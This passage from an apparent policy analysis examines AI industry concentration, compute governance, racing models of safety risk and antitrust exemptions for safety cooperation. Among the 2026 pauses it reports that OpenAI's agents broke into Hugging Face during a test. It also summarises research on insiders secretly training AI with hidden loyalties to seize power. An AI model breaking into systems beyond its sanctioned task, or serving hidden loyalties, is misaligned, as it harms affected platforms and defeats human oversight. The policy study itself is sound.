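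Integration has also produced most of the competition Nvidia faces. Google and Amazon together ship about seven times as much AI computing power as AMD, the largest US challenger without a big cloud business. The model bill would not affect these chip businesses, but a rule separating chips from clouds would threaten Nvidia's strongest rivals.

Size is also a problem for public programmes. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital expenditure of about $170 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Policy Circle's *US Big Tech's AI race is becoming a race for monopoly*. The $750 million that the Defense Production Act fund may hold would cover about ten hours of that spending. A public cluster large enough to affect prices would cost many billions and compete for the same scarce chips. Its chips would also age quickly, as the H100s in Dodge's 2024 plan already have.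 Private companies' chips age just as quickly, but the loss falls on shareholders rather than taxpayers.

### The race with China

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and by as little as four. Opponents of intervention conclude that a break-up is too risky for the US. They argue that managers at the three largest cloud companies would spend a year dividing up staff, contracts and data centres, and that even a six-month delay would use up most of the lead. Policy Circle, which rejects the argument, calls it "seductively simple" and reports that the Trump administration has accepted much of it.

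The Free State Foundation's *Sanders' AI Bill Is a Red Herring and Blackburn's Has Problems* (2026) adds that compliance costs fall hardest on startups. The paper was criticising a broad federal AI bill with testing and licensing rules, so the point applies only loosely to separation. The foundation, a free-market think tank, also calls "robust competition among American companies" a precondition for national competitiveness. Antimonopoly writers would agree, but they doubt that such competition will survive if the government leaves the largest companies alone.

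One reason to share their doubt is that large incumbents may be less inventive. Jack Corrigan argues in The Capitol Forum's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition with Jack Corrigan* that they tend to invest in incremental improvements to their existing businesses. Google's record in AI is a partial counterexample, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek supports Corrigan's argument. CCIA cites DeepSeek's success with relatively few top-end chips as proof that newcomers can compete. If they can, the US depends less on the budgets of its largest companies than the China argument assumes.

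There may also be more than one race. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that China's policymakers and AI industry focus more on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than on reaching human-level AI first. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises the belief in Washington that the US can "lock in" its advantage through chips, clouds and frontier models. In a race for adoption, cheap access for ordinary businesses may matter more than when the next large training run happens.

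The China argument is therefore most persuasive against a rapid break-up. How persuasive it is against a neutrality duty depends on who needs the chips. In the earlier example of two developers competing for 10,000 chips, an equal split delayed the affiliate but saved its rival much more time, which is a loss for the country only if the affiliate was the better developer.

### Rules for a changing market

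Regulators have often based rules on distinctions that technology then blurred or made obsolete, as the FCC did in data processing and television. Opponents of intervention infer that in a fast-moving market a bad rule is likely to outlast a monopoly, because competitors can undermine a monopoly but have no power to repeal a law.

Oxera (2025), an economic consultancy, asks whether competition authorities are overreacting in AI because critics accused them of acting too late in earlier digital markets. ICLE, a free-market research centre, sees little need for new law, arguing that disputes about AI assistants built into phones and messaging apps resemble older disputes over vertical integration and self-preferencing. In comments to the US Justice Department, ICLE asked for competition policy based on clear rules, precedent and a record of evidence.

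CCIA presents Europe as a warning, claiming that the EU lags in AI because of its many digital laws. The AI Act does not explain the lag well, since the EU adopted it a year after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Older laws may have contributed, but so may lower investment. The US invested more than twice as much in AI in 2025 as other OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*.

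Inaction can also be a mistake. The US consumer group Public Knowledge points out that Facebook bought Instagram just as the move to mobile phones threatened its position. The OECD warns that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may leave market concentration that is very hard to undo.

### Seventeen new leaders

The best evidence that competition is working comes from the model layer. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index and records how long each model stays at the top. GPT-4 led for almost a year. The lead then changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. The table lists the six longest leads in chronological order, along with each leader's replacement, inferred from release dates.

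| Model | Reached the top | Days there | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |

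Companies keep the lead longer than models do, because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model. It led for 194 days in a row with o1-mini and o1. By Epoch AI's scores, it also led from December 2025 until the data end in June 2026. The leading models all appear to come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Some of the leads are also too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A later Epoch AI table puts Claude Fable 5 0.3 points behind, and each model's confidence interval is more than ten points wide. A near tie hardly weakens the case for competition, since it gives customers two equally good choices. The ranking also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on realistic office work, two Anthropic models came first, followed by models from OpenAI and Meta.

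The number of competitors has grown as well. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, though some of the increase may reflect better coverage by the firm that collects the data. A more useful count, of developers that offer the best available performance at some price, rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically kept such a position for only a few months.

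Public Knowledge expects AI to tip towards monopoly or oligopoly because skilled researchers are scarce and computing is expensive. So far the evidence counts against a monopoly in models, but not against an oligopoly of three companies at the top. These three are not fully independent, since Google's parent owns part of Anthropic. Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that such crossholdings distort competition.

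### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Prices have fallen quickly too. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. The OECD finds that token prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year.

The cost of finishing a task has fallen less clearly, because AI agents use many more tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a chatbot's 2,000-token answer costs 2 cents, and an 80% price cut reduces that to 0.4 cents. But an agent that searches, writes and checks its work might use 100,000 tokens on the same request, which costs 20 cents even at the lower price. Customers who were happy with the chatbot's answer still save money, but those who need the agent's better work to keep up with competitors may pay more. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI could rise.

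Falling prices also don't prove that a market is competitive. A monopolist passes on part of any cost saving to its customers, and a company may sell at a loss to drive out rivals, a tactic that Vipra and Korinek want regulators to watch for. Developers' profit margins would help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders seldom see the margin on a particular model.

### Less turnover in chips and clouds

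While 17 models took the lead in turn, Nvidia stayed first in chips and Amazon in cloud computing. CCIA points out that investors put roughly $8 billion into AI chip startups in both 2021 and 2022, yet none of these startups is among the five largest suppliers in 2026. New cloud companies have done somewhat better, taking a little of the hyperscalers' share.

Competition among model developers can't make up for weak competition in the layers beneath them. In the earlier example of two markups, competition among developers would remove only the developer's markup, cutting the price from 80 to 60. The cloud company would still charge its markup of 40, which competition among cloud companies would remove. Real cloud companies have rivals, so the example exaggerates the problem.

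CCIA claims that competition in hardware prevents any single company from stifling innovation by controlling computing. Two months earlier, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) described a much tighter market. One cloud provider wrote internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. A provider also wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups, which needed chips for short periods and could not commit to long contracts.

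The report is more cautious about favouritism than Ramzanali's summary of it. FTC staff saw indications that the partnerships' needs had at times left other developers with too little computing power, but did not know whether the shortage had since eased. They also could not tell whether the partners' discounts were larger than those other big customers negotiated. The evidence shows a serious shortage, which might have hurt startups even if no cloud provider had owned a stake in a developer.

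Some of the competition in chips may be a result of government intervention. The Financial Times opinion article *AI poses a new antitrust problem* argues that Google can compete with Nvidia because the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip architecture company Arm. This probably overstates the lawsuit's effect, since Google announced its first TPU in 2016, four years before the attempted purchase. The lawsuit was also an ordinary merger case, the kind of enforcement that CCIA accepts.

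### What would justify intervention

Someone who prefers to leave the industry alone can still say in advance what would change their mind. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, takes roughly this position. It says sustained, intense competition is possible, though targeted rules may be necessary at chokepoints, such as access to a user's own history with a service.

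For compute, the most convincing evidence would be allocation records showing that a cloud provider refused chips to a rival developer that had offered the same price and contract length as the provider's own affiliate. A single case would call for ordinary antitrust enforcement. If several providers did it repeatedly, a neutrality duty would be reasonable. If they continued despite that duty, the argument for separation would be hard to reject. It would also be a bad sign if cloud prices stayed high after the shortage ended and cheaper newcomers still failed to win customers.

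To justify intervention in the market for models, one developer would have to stay ahead by more than the margin of error for well over a year, while prices for a given quality stopped falling even though computing was getting cheaper. GPT-4's long lead would not have met this test, because rivals caught up without help. The OECD also worries that developers could give only large incumbents access to the most capable models. Doing so would justify intervention sooner, unless the developer had a genuine safety reason.

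Unlike benchmark scores and token prices, records of how chips are allocated are private. The FTC had to order five companies to answer its questions, took a year to publish the results and blacked out many of the details. People who want governments to wait for evidence therefore have good reason to support a rule that leaves every company's structure as it is but requires the largest cloud providers to report who asked for chips, who got them and on what terms.

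## Does concentration make dangerous AI development easier to oversee?

Having few chip makers and cloud providers helps a government oversee AI development because those companies can monitor their customers. It is less obvious that having few developers helps, since the developers are the companies the government wants to supervise.

### Fewer companies to inspect, and more powerful ones

A team of inspectors can spend ten times as long at each developer if it oversees three developers instead of thirty. Agreements between developers are also easier to police when there are fewer developers. If every developer has to check on every other one, there are 3 pairs among three developers and 45 among ten.

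Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to each frontier developer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. This kind of inspection would be hard to extend to many companies. Anthropic later hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article that opposes his plans. Few startups could pay $200 million a year, though a smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators.

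The argument against concentration is that inspectors have less power over a very large company. It can afford more lobbyists and lawyers, and if government agencies depend on its models, suspending those models would hurt the government too. If the company or the government misused the models, others might have no comparable system with which to defend themselves.

Governments can still act against a large developer. In 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, because of their cyber abilities, and kept the controls in place for 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Customers could use competitors' models in the meantime, but the same controls would have harmed the country much more if Anthropic had been the only supplier.

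### A race between two teams or five

The best-known argument that more developers mean more danger comes from a mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four other variables:

- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
- μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety.
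- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

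Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut raises the probability of disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), which leaves a 1 − μ/(*en*) probability of disaster. If μ/(*en*) is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

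If μ and *e* are both 1, the probability is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With five teams, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and his colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a bitter race in which cutting corners helps a lot and for a milder one in which capability matters more.

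| What each team knows | Bitter race (μ = 1, *e* = 1), two teams | Five teams | Milder race (μ = 5, *e* = 0.5), two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams makes the bitter race more dangerous, whatever the teams know about capability. In the milder race, adding teams reduces the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take chances with safety, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

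The AI industry is closest to the bottom row, because benchmarks and product releases show developers roughly where they stand. In that case, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of only 10%. Extra teams raise the risk in this case because they shrink the expected lead, μ/(*n* + 1), but each one adds less risk than the one before. In the bitter race, a third team raises the risk by about 8 percentage points and a fourth by 5. The near-ties at the top of Epoch AI's index suggest that three developers are already enough to leave the leader little room for caution.

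Separating clouds from models would not change the number of developers, but it could increase enmity between them. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and so profits if Anthropic succeeds, but section 101 of the Vanderbilt model bill could force it to choose between that stake and its cloud. In the race model, when teams know nothing about capability, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.8 to 1 increases the two-team risk from 37.5% to 50%. A neutrality duty might shrink the leader's advantage by giving its rivals chips sooner, and public compute might add teams.

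The model can indicate only the likely direction of these effects, since nobody has measured μ or *e* for the AI industry. It also assumes that one race decides everything and that no regulator sets a minimum level of safety. With an effective minimum, the number of developers would matter much less.

### One project instead of several

If fewer teams are safer, a single team might seem safest. Some proposals are based on CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries fund together. The milder ones would pool computing for safety research and leave companies free to develop their own models. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in 2023 and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Others have suggested a national project, like the one that built the first atomic bomb.

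Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, tentatively opposed a single national project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate too much power. It would end the race among Western developers but might intensify the one with China. They were also unsure whether it would protect its secrets better, since it would have fewer systems to secure but be a more attractive target.

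In the racing model, whether a merger of American teams reduces the risk of disaster depends on how China reacts. Suppose two American teams and one Chinese team know nothing about capability, μ is 1 and enmity is 0.6. The risk of disaster is 44%. If the American teams merge and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 17%. But if the merger alarms China enough to raise enmity to 1 on both sides, the risk is 50%.

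The racing model also leaves out what the winner does with a safe and obedient AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use one to seize power. Past coups needed soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to take part. A leader who replaced them with AI systems would need far fewer willing people. The leader could openly make the systems loyal to himself, or an insider could secretly train them to follow the insider's orders. A group could also gain exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning or hacking.

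Exclusive access is most likely if there is only one project, so Davidson and his colleagues want several institutions to share the most powerful capabilities. They also want auditors to look for hidden loyalties, which would be easier with few developers. A small number of developers under separate control may therefore be safer than one or many. An international project could also divide control, but only if no member government could use the models without the others' consent.

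### Pauses and endorsements in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

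These pauses are weak evidence that developers can coordinate, because each company decided separately after its own incidents. But they do suggest that large developers can afford to be cautious. A startup with six months of money left might find a pause of several weeks much harder.

Anthropic's safety policy shows that competition still limits this caution. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The racing model predicts similar behaviour when teams know each other's capabilities.

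In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei tried to solve this problem by asking the government to let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Thirty chief executives would probably not have responded so quickly, which supports the view that a small group can reach agreement more easily.

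But the endorsements did not commit anyone to a schedule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been holding safety talks for several weeks, but Asianet Newsable's summary of a Bloomberg report indicates that these were about safety cooperation rather than a general slowdown. An agreement among the leaders would also leave out smaller and foreign developers. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group that large US developers belong to, put the American lead over foreign models at four to six months. If the leaders paused for longer than that, a developer outside the agreement could overtake them.

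### Lobbying over safety laws

The largest companies have a mixed record of defeating laws they dislike in the United States, although critics of concentration would expect them to succeed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a tax bill, even though the ban was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). A second attempt to pass a ban, through the annual defence bill, also appeared to have failed by December.

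CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law, but most bills fail for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, but he signed it. CCIA estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

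The leading developers have had more success in shaping laws than in stopping them. The journalist Rebecca Kern reports in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape safety legislation in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law will still require annual independent audits from 2028. Kern expects the industry to put up less resistance to a federal law modelled on the state ones.

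Anthropic and OpenAI do not always want the same policies. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's support for successively stronger state laws with OpenAI's efforts to align the states around a common baseline. Smaller companies lobby too. More than 200 startups, investors and other companies launched the Little Tech Association in July 2026, and it soon opposed a possible ban on Chinese open-weight models. Companies in a less concentrated industry would still lobby, but they would be less likely to take a single position.

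### Safety agreements under antitrust law

Two developers that agree to delay their models might break antitrust law, although either could legally delay its own model independently. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares how much an agreement harms competition with how much it helps competition.

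Just Security warns that a joint limit on releases could look like an agreement to restrict output, which may be illegal whatever its effects. Safety is also a poor defence under the rule of reason. A professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

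Sharing information about threats carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a close parallel with AI developers warning each other about model vulnerabilities or malicious users. It distinguishes such warnings from discussions about release dates or training investment, which affect how the companies compete.

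Developers have nevertheless been cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation by foreign developers. The two agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Companies can still ask the Justice Department for a letter about a specific plan, but getting one often takes months.

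Agency guidance also can't prevent private lawsuits. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under the Sherman Act, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The case may fail because publicly supporting a proposal is not the same as agreeing to carry it out, but it could still discourage companies from discussing a slowdown.

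Regulation would avoid most of the problem, because developers bound by the same law would not need to make an agreement with each other. Amodei calls regulating all US frontier developers the most effective way to slow the pace. Senate negotiators were discussing a bill in September that would let the government demand proof of reasonable precautions, but President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

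### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a narrower solution on 23 July 2026. Their bill, S. 5105, is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would create an antitrust exemption for cooperation on six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
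- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

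The exemption has different conditions for sharing information and for agreeing on a slowdown.

| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Only to address a covered risk | Only to reduce a covered risk |
| Notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required in advance, describing the risk and the restriction |
| Government approval | Not required | Not required |
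| Explicit exclusion of price-fixing, market division and boycotts | Yes | No |

The word "only" allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. For example, three developers might agree to hold back models with a certain hacking ability for 60 days. If a customer sued and found emails about using the delay to earn more from older models, the defence could fail, and the companies would then face the usual antitrust penalties.

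The missing exclusion in the last row is a weakness because the bill protects agreements to limit the "use" of AI as well as its development. For example, three developers could agree to stop supplying a coding tool they considered unsafe, which would be a boycott if they did it to harm a competitor. The purpose test should rule out the worst cases, but Congress could remove the doubt by applying the same exclusions to both kinds of cooperation.

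The bill also sets no time limit on a joint delay and keeps the notices secret from the public, so a customer or smaller competitor might not learn that an agreement existed. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose. If they did prove it, the department would have to show that the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall, and showing higher prices or slower innovation would not be enough.

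The Senate referred S. 5105 to its Judiciary Committee, according to the bill-tracking page *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (wtfvote.us, 2026). The bill's sponsors also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Bloomberg also reported that the defence bill included the Schiff–Banks text. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described efforts to add chip export rules to it, and it was unclear whether the exemption would survive. If Congress does not pass S. 5105 in some form before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027,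 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Antimonopoly groups and the exemption

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, lists no antimonopoly group among the bill's endorsers. The endorsers include Google, trade associations and AI safety groups such as Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm.

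Prominent antimonopoly figures oppose an exemption or see no need for one, although they were mostly responding to Amodei's request, not this bill. Lina Khan said existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law already permits legitimate safety work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the government takes the lead.

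Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chairman, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption made him "deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI said it did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

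Supporters of the bill reply that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Just Security, in an article by members of a group that advised the sponsors, notes that Congress passed a similar exemption for cybersecurity in 2015, 20 months after the agencies issued their guidance. This is a good argument for protecting exchanges of threat information, which do little harm to competition. It is weaker for joint delays, where customers go without a product they would otherwise have had and the companies themselves decide whether the danger justifies the delay.

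Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would give that decision to the government. It would also impose structural separation by barring a chartered company from owning both computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it. The government would test high-risk systems in its own isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown without waiting for competitors to agree.

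## Can a cloud provider serve all customers equally and still screen them?

Advocates of compute governance, like supporters of structural separation, want cloud providers to be independent of AI developers. A provider that profits from a developer's success has a conflict of interest when it checks how the developer uses its chips. Heim and colleagues therefore want rules that ensure "sufficient independence between compute providers and their customers", and point out that many industries already restrict what platform owners may do on their own platforms.

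Neutrality and oversight no longer align once the provider is independent. It would have to treat similar customers alike under a neutrality duty, but question some customers more closely than others and turn a few away under an oversight scheme.

### Reporting on a laboratory the cloud owns

Suppose the law requires a provider to suspend any developer that starts a very large training run without notifying the government. A developer that rents 30,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour breaks this rule and is suspended for 60 days. The provider loses about $130 million in rent, although it can recover most of that if another customer wants the chips. If it also owns 14% of the developer, and the delay costs the developer $2 billion, the provider loses another $280 million, which it cannot recover by renting out the chips. If the developer is the provider's own laboratory, the provider loses the whole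 $2 billion, and the employees who should report the violation work for the same chief executive as those who committed it.

Structural separation would remove the second and third losses but not the lost rent. An independent provider could still be tempted to overlook a violation by its biggest customer, especially when chips are plentiful and the customer could easily leave. Besides inspections, Heim and colleagues suggest licensing providers and supervising them somewhat like banks. A provider that filed false reports could then lose its licence or its access to the newest chips.

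Section 101 of the Vanderbilt model bill would make cloud providers independent of AI developers, but it might also make the providers' checks on developers illegal. Its broad test of a "beneficial interest" covers access to sensitive information and influence over strategy. A provider that verifies a training run learns how much compute an unreleased model took, and a provider that can halt the run can affect the developer's plans. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting information and powers that a provider uses only to carry out a legal duty.

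### What section 203 keeps and what it deletes

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a know-your-customer rule for the cloud. Under the rule, described in *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes. The proposal combined two executive orders. The first Trump administration had ordered providers to identify foreign customers, as a defence against hacking, and the Biden administration added a duty to report those who trained large AI models.

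Section 203 of the model bill would give BIS 90 days to finalise the identification rule and order it to remove everything about training large models. Ramzanali explains the deletion by pointing to civil society groups' objections that the reporting duty did not reflect proven risks and could not be administered, citing comments by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He adds that other commenters questioned the legal authority behind both orders.

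Lack of legal authority is a weak reason to delete the reporting duty. The duty lost its original basis when President Trump revoked the Biden order in 2025, but Congress could supply a new one in the same sentence it uses to support the identification rule. The objection that the duty would be hard to administer is stronger. The proposal concerned models that foreign customers could use for malicious cyber activity, and a provider can't judge a model's abilities from outside. But it can count chips and hours, and it can usually tell training from other work. A duty to report only those facts would be fairly easy to carry out.

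Reporting large training runs is meant to help the government identify which developers to ask about their safety tests. A large run does not prove danger, but waiting for a proven risk would mean asking after the model existed.

Section 203 keeps the broad part of the proposal, which would require providers to identify every foreign customer, including one that rents a single server. It drops the narrower part, so a provider could know that a foreign company had rented 30,000 chips for three months, and know its owners' names, without having to tell anyone. Heim and colleagues report that critics consider identifying every foreign customer ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and a handicap for US providers abroad. Heim and colleagues don't defend the requirement, and would limit their own scheme to the few customers that use compute on the scale of frontier AI.

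The original proposal also had gaps. It covered only foreign customers, so nobody outside an American developer would have checked the developer's account of its training. The government could have made a provider restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking, but it would have had no explicit power to stop customers from training models they might later misuse.

### The export rule of November 2026

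The 2024 proposal has probably never taken effect. The database of AI laws AGORA lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, but the entry is based on a copy collected in March 2025. Ramzanali still treated the proposal as unfinished that September, and noted that the second Trump administration had suggested including know-your-customer requirements in its replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chip exports worldwide.

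The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies mainly to chip suppliers. Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. But those companies could arguably still rent the same chips from a data centre in a third country, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around those restrictions.

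A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China, Russia or any of 20 other places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A developer with that many would need ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to customers using far less computing than frontier developers. It covers running models as well as training them, with an exception for commercial recommender systems.

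The rule gives data centres a strong reason to identify their customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to supply the information, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use. A data centre that promised its customers anonymity could therefore have trouble buying chips. The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of a restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not allow this. Parties to some existing arrangements have 90 days to get a licence.

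This rule covers part of what the 2024 proposal would have covered, and some foreign data centres it would have missed. But because it applies to exports, it does much less about data centres in the United States. It also doesn't require anyone to identify who is training a large model in London or California.

Under the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for recipients with US headquarters, subject to reporting. A Malaysian cloud company may wait for a licence while Amazon's data centre nearby gets its chips. The government may have good reason to trust Amazon more, but the rule still helps US hyperscalers against local competitors, which antimonopoly writers might dislike.

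### When are two customers similar?

Section 102 of the model bill forbids discrimination among "similarly situated users" but omits the phrase "lawful and reasonable use," which appears in Ramzanali's summary. A court would therefore have to decide whether a careful developer and a careless one are similarly situated. If the court compares only commercial facts, such as order size and credit, the two would count as similar.

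Section 302, where a drafter might put exceptions, also contains none for safety. It says that the bill does not limit the antitrust agencies' authority or "the application of any law". That should protect a provider that refuses a customer because another law, such as an export rule, requires it to, but it would not protect one that refuses on its own judgement of the danger.

A wrong refusal could be expensive for a provider. If it refuses a developer that wants 69 million chip-hours at $3 each, and the developer has to pay $4 elsewhere, the developer loses $69 million. Section 301 would let the developer sue for three times that amount, about $208 million, which is as much as the provider would have charged for the whole job. The provider would face no similar claim under the bill for accepting a dangerous customer, so its lawyers would tell it to accept.

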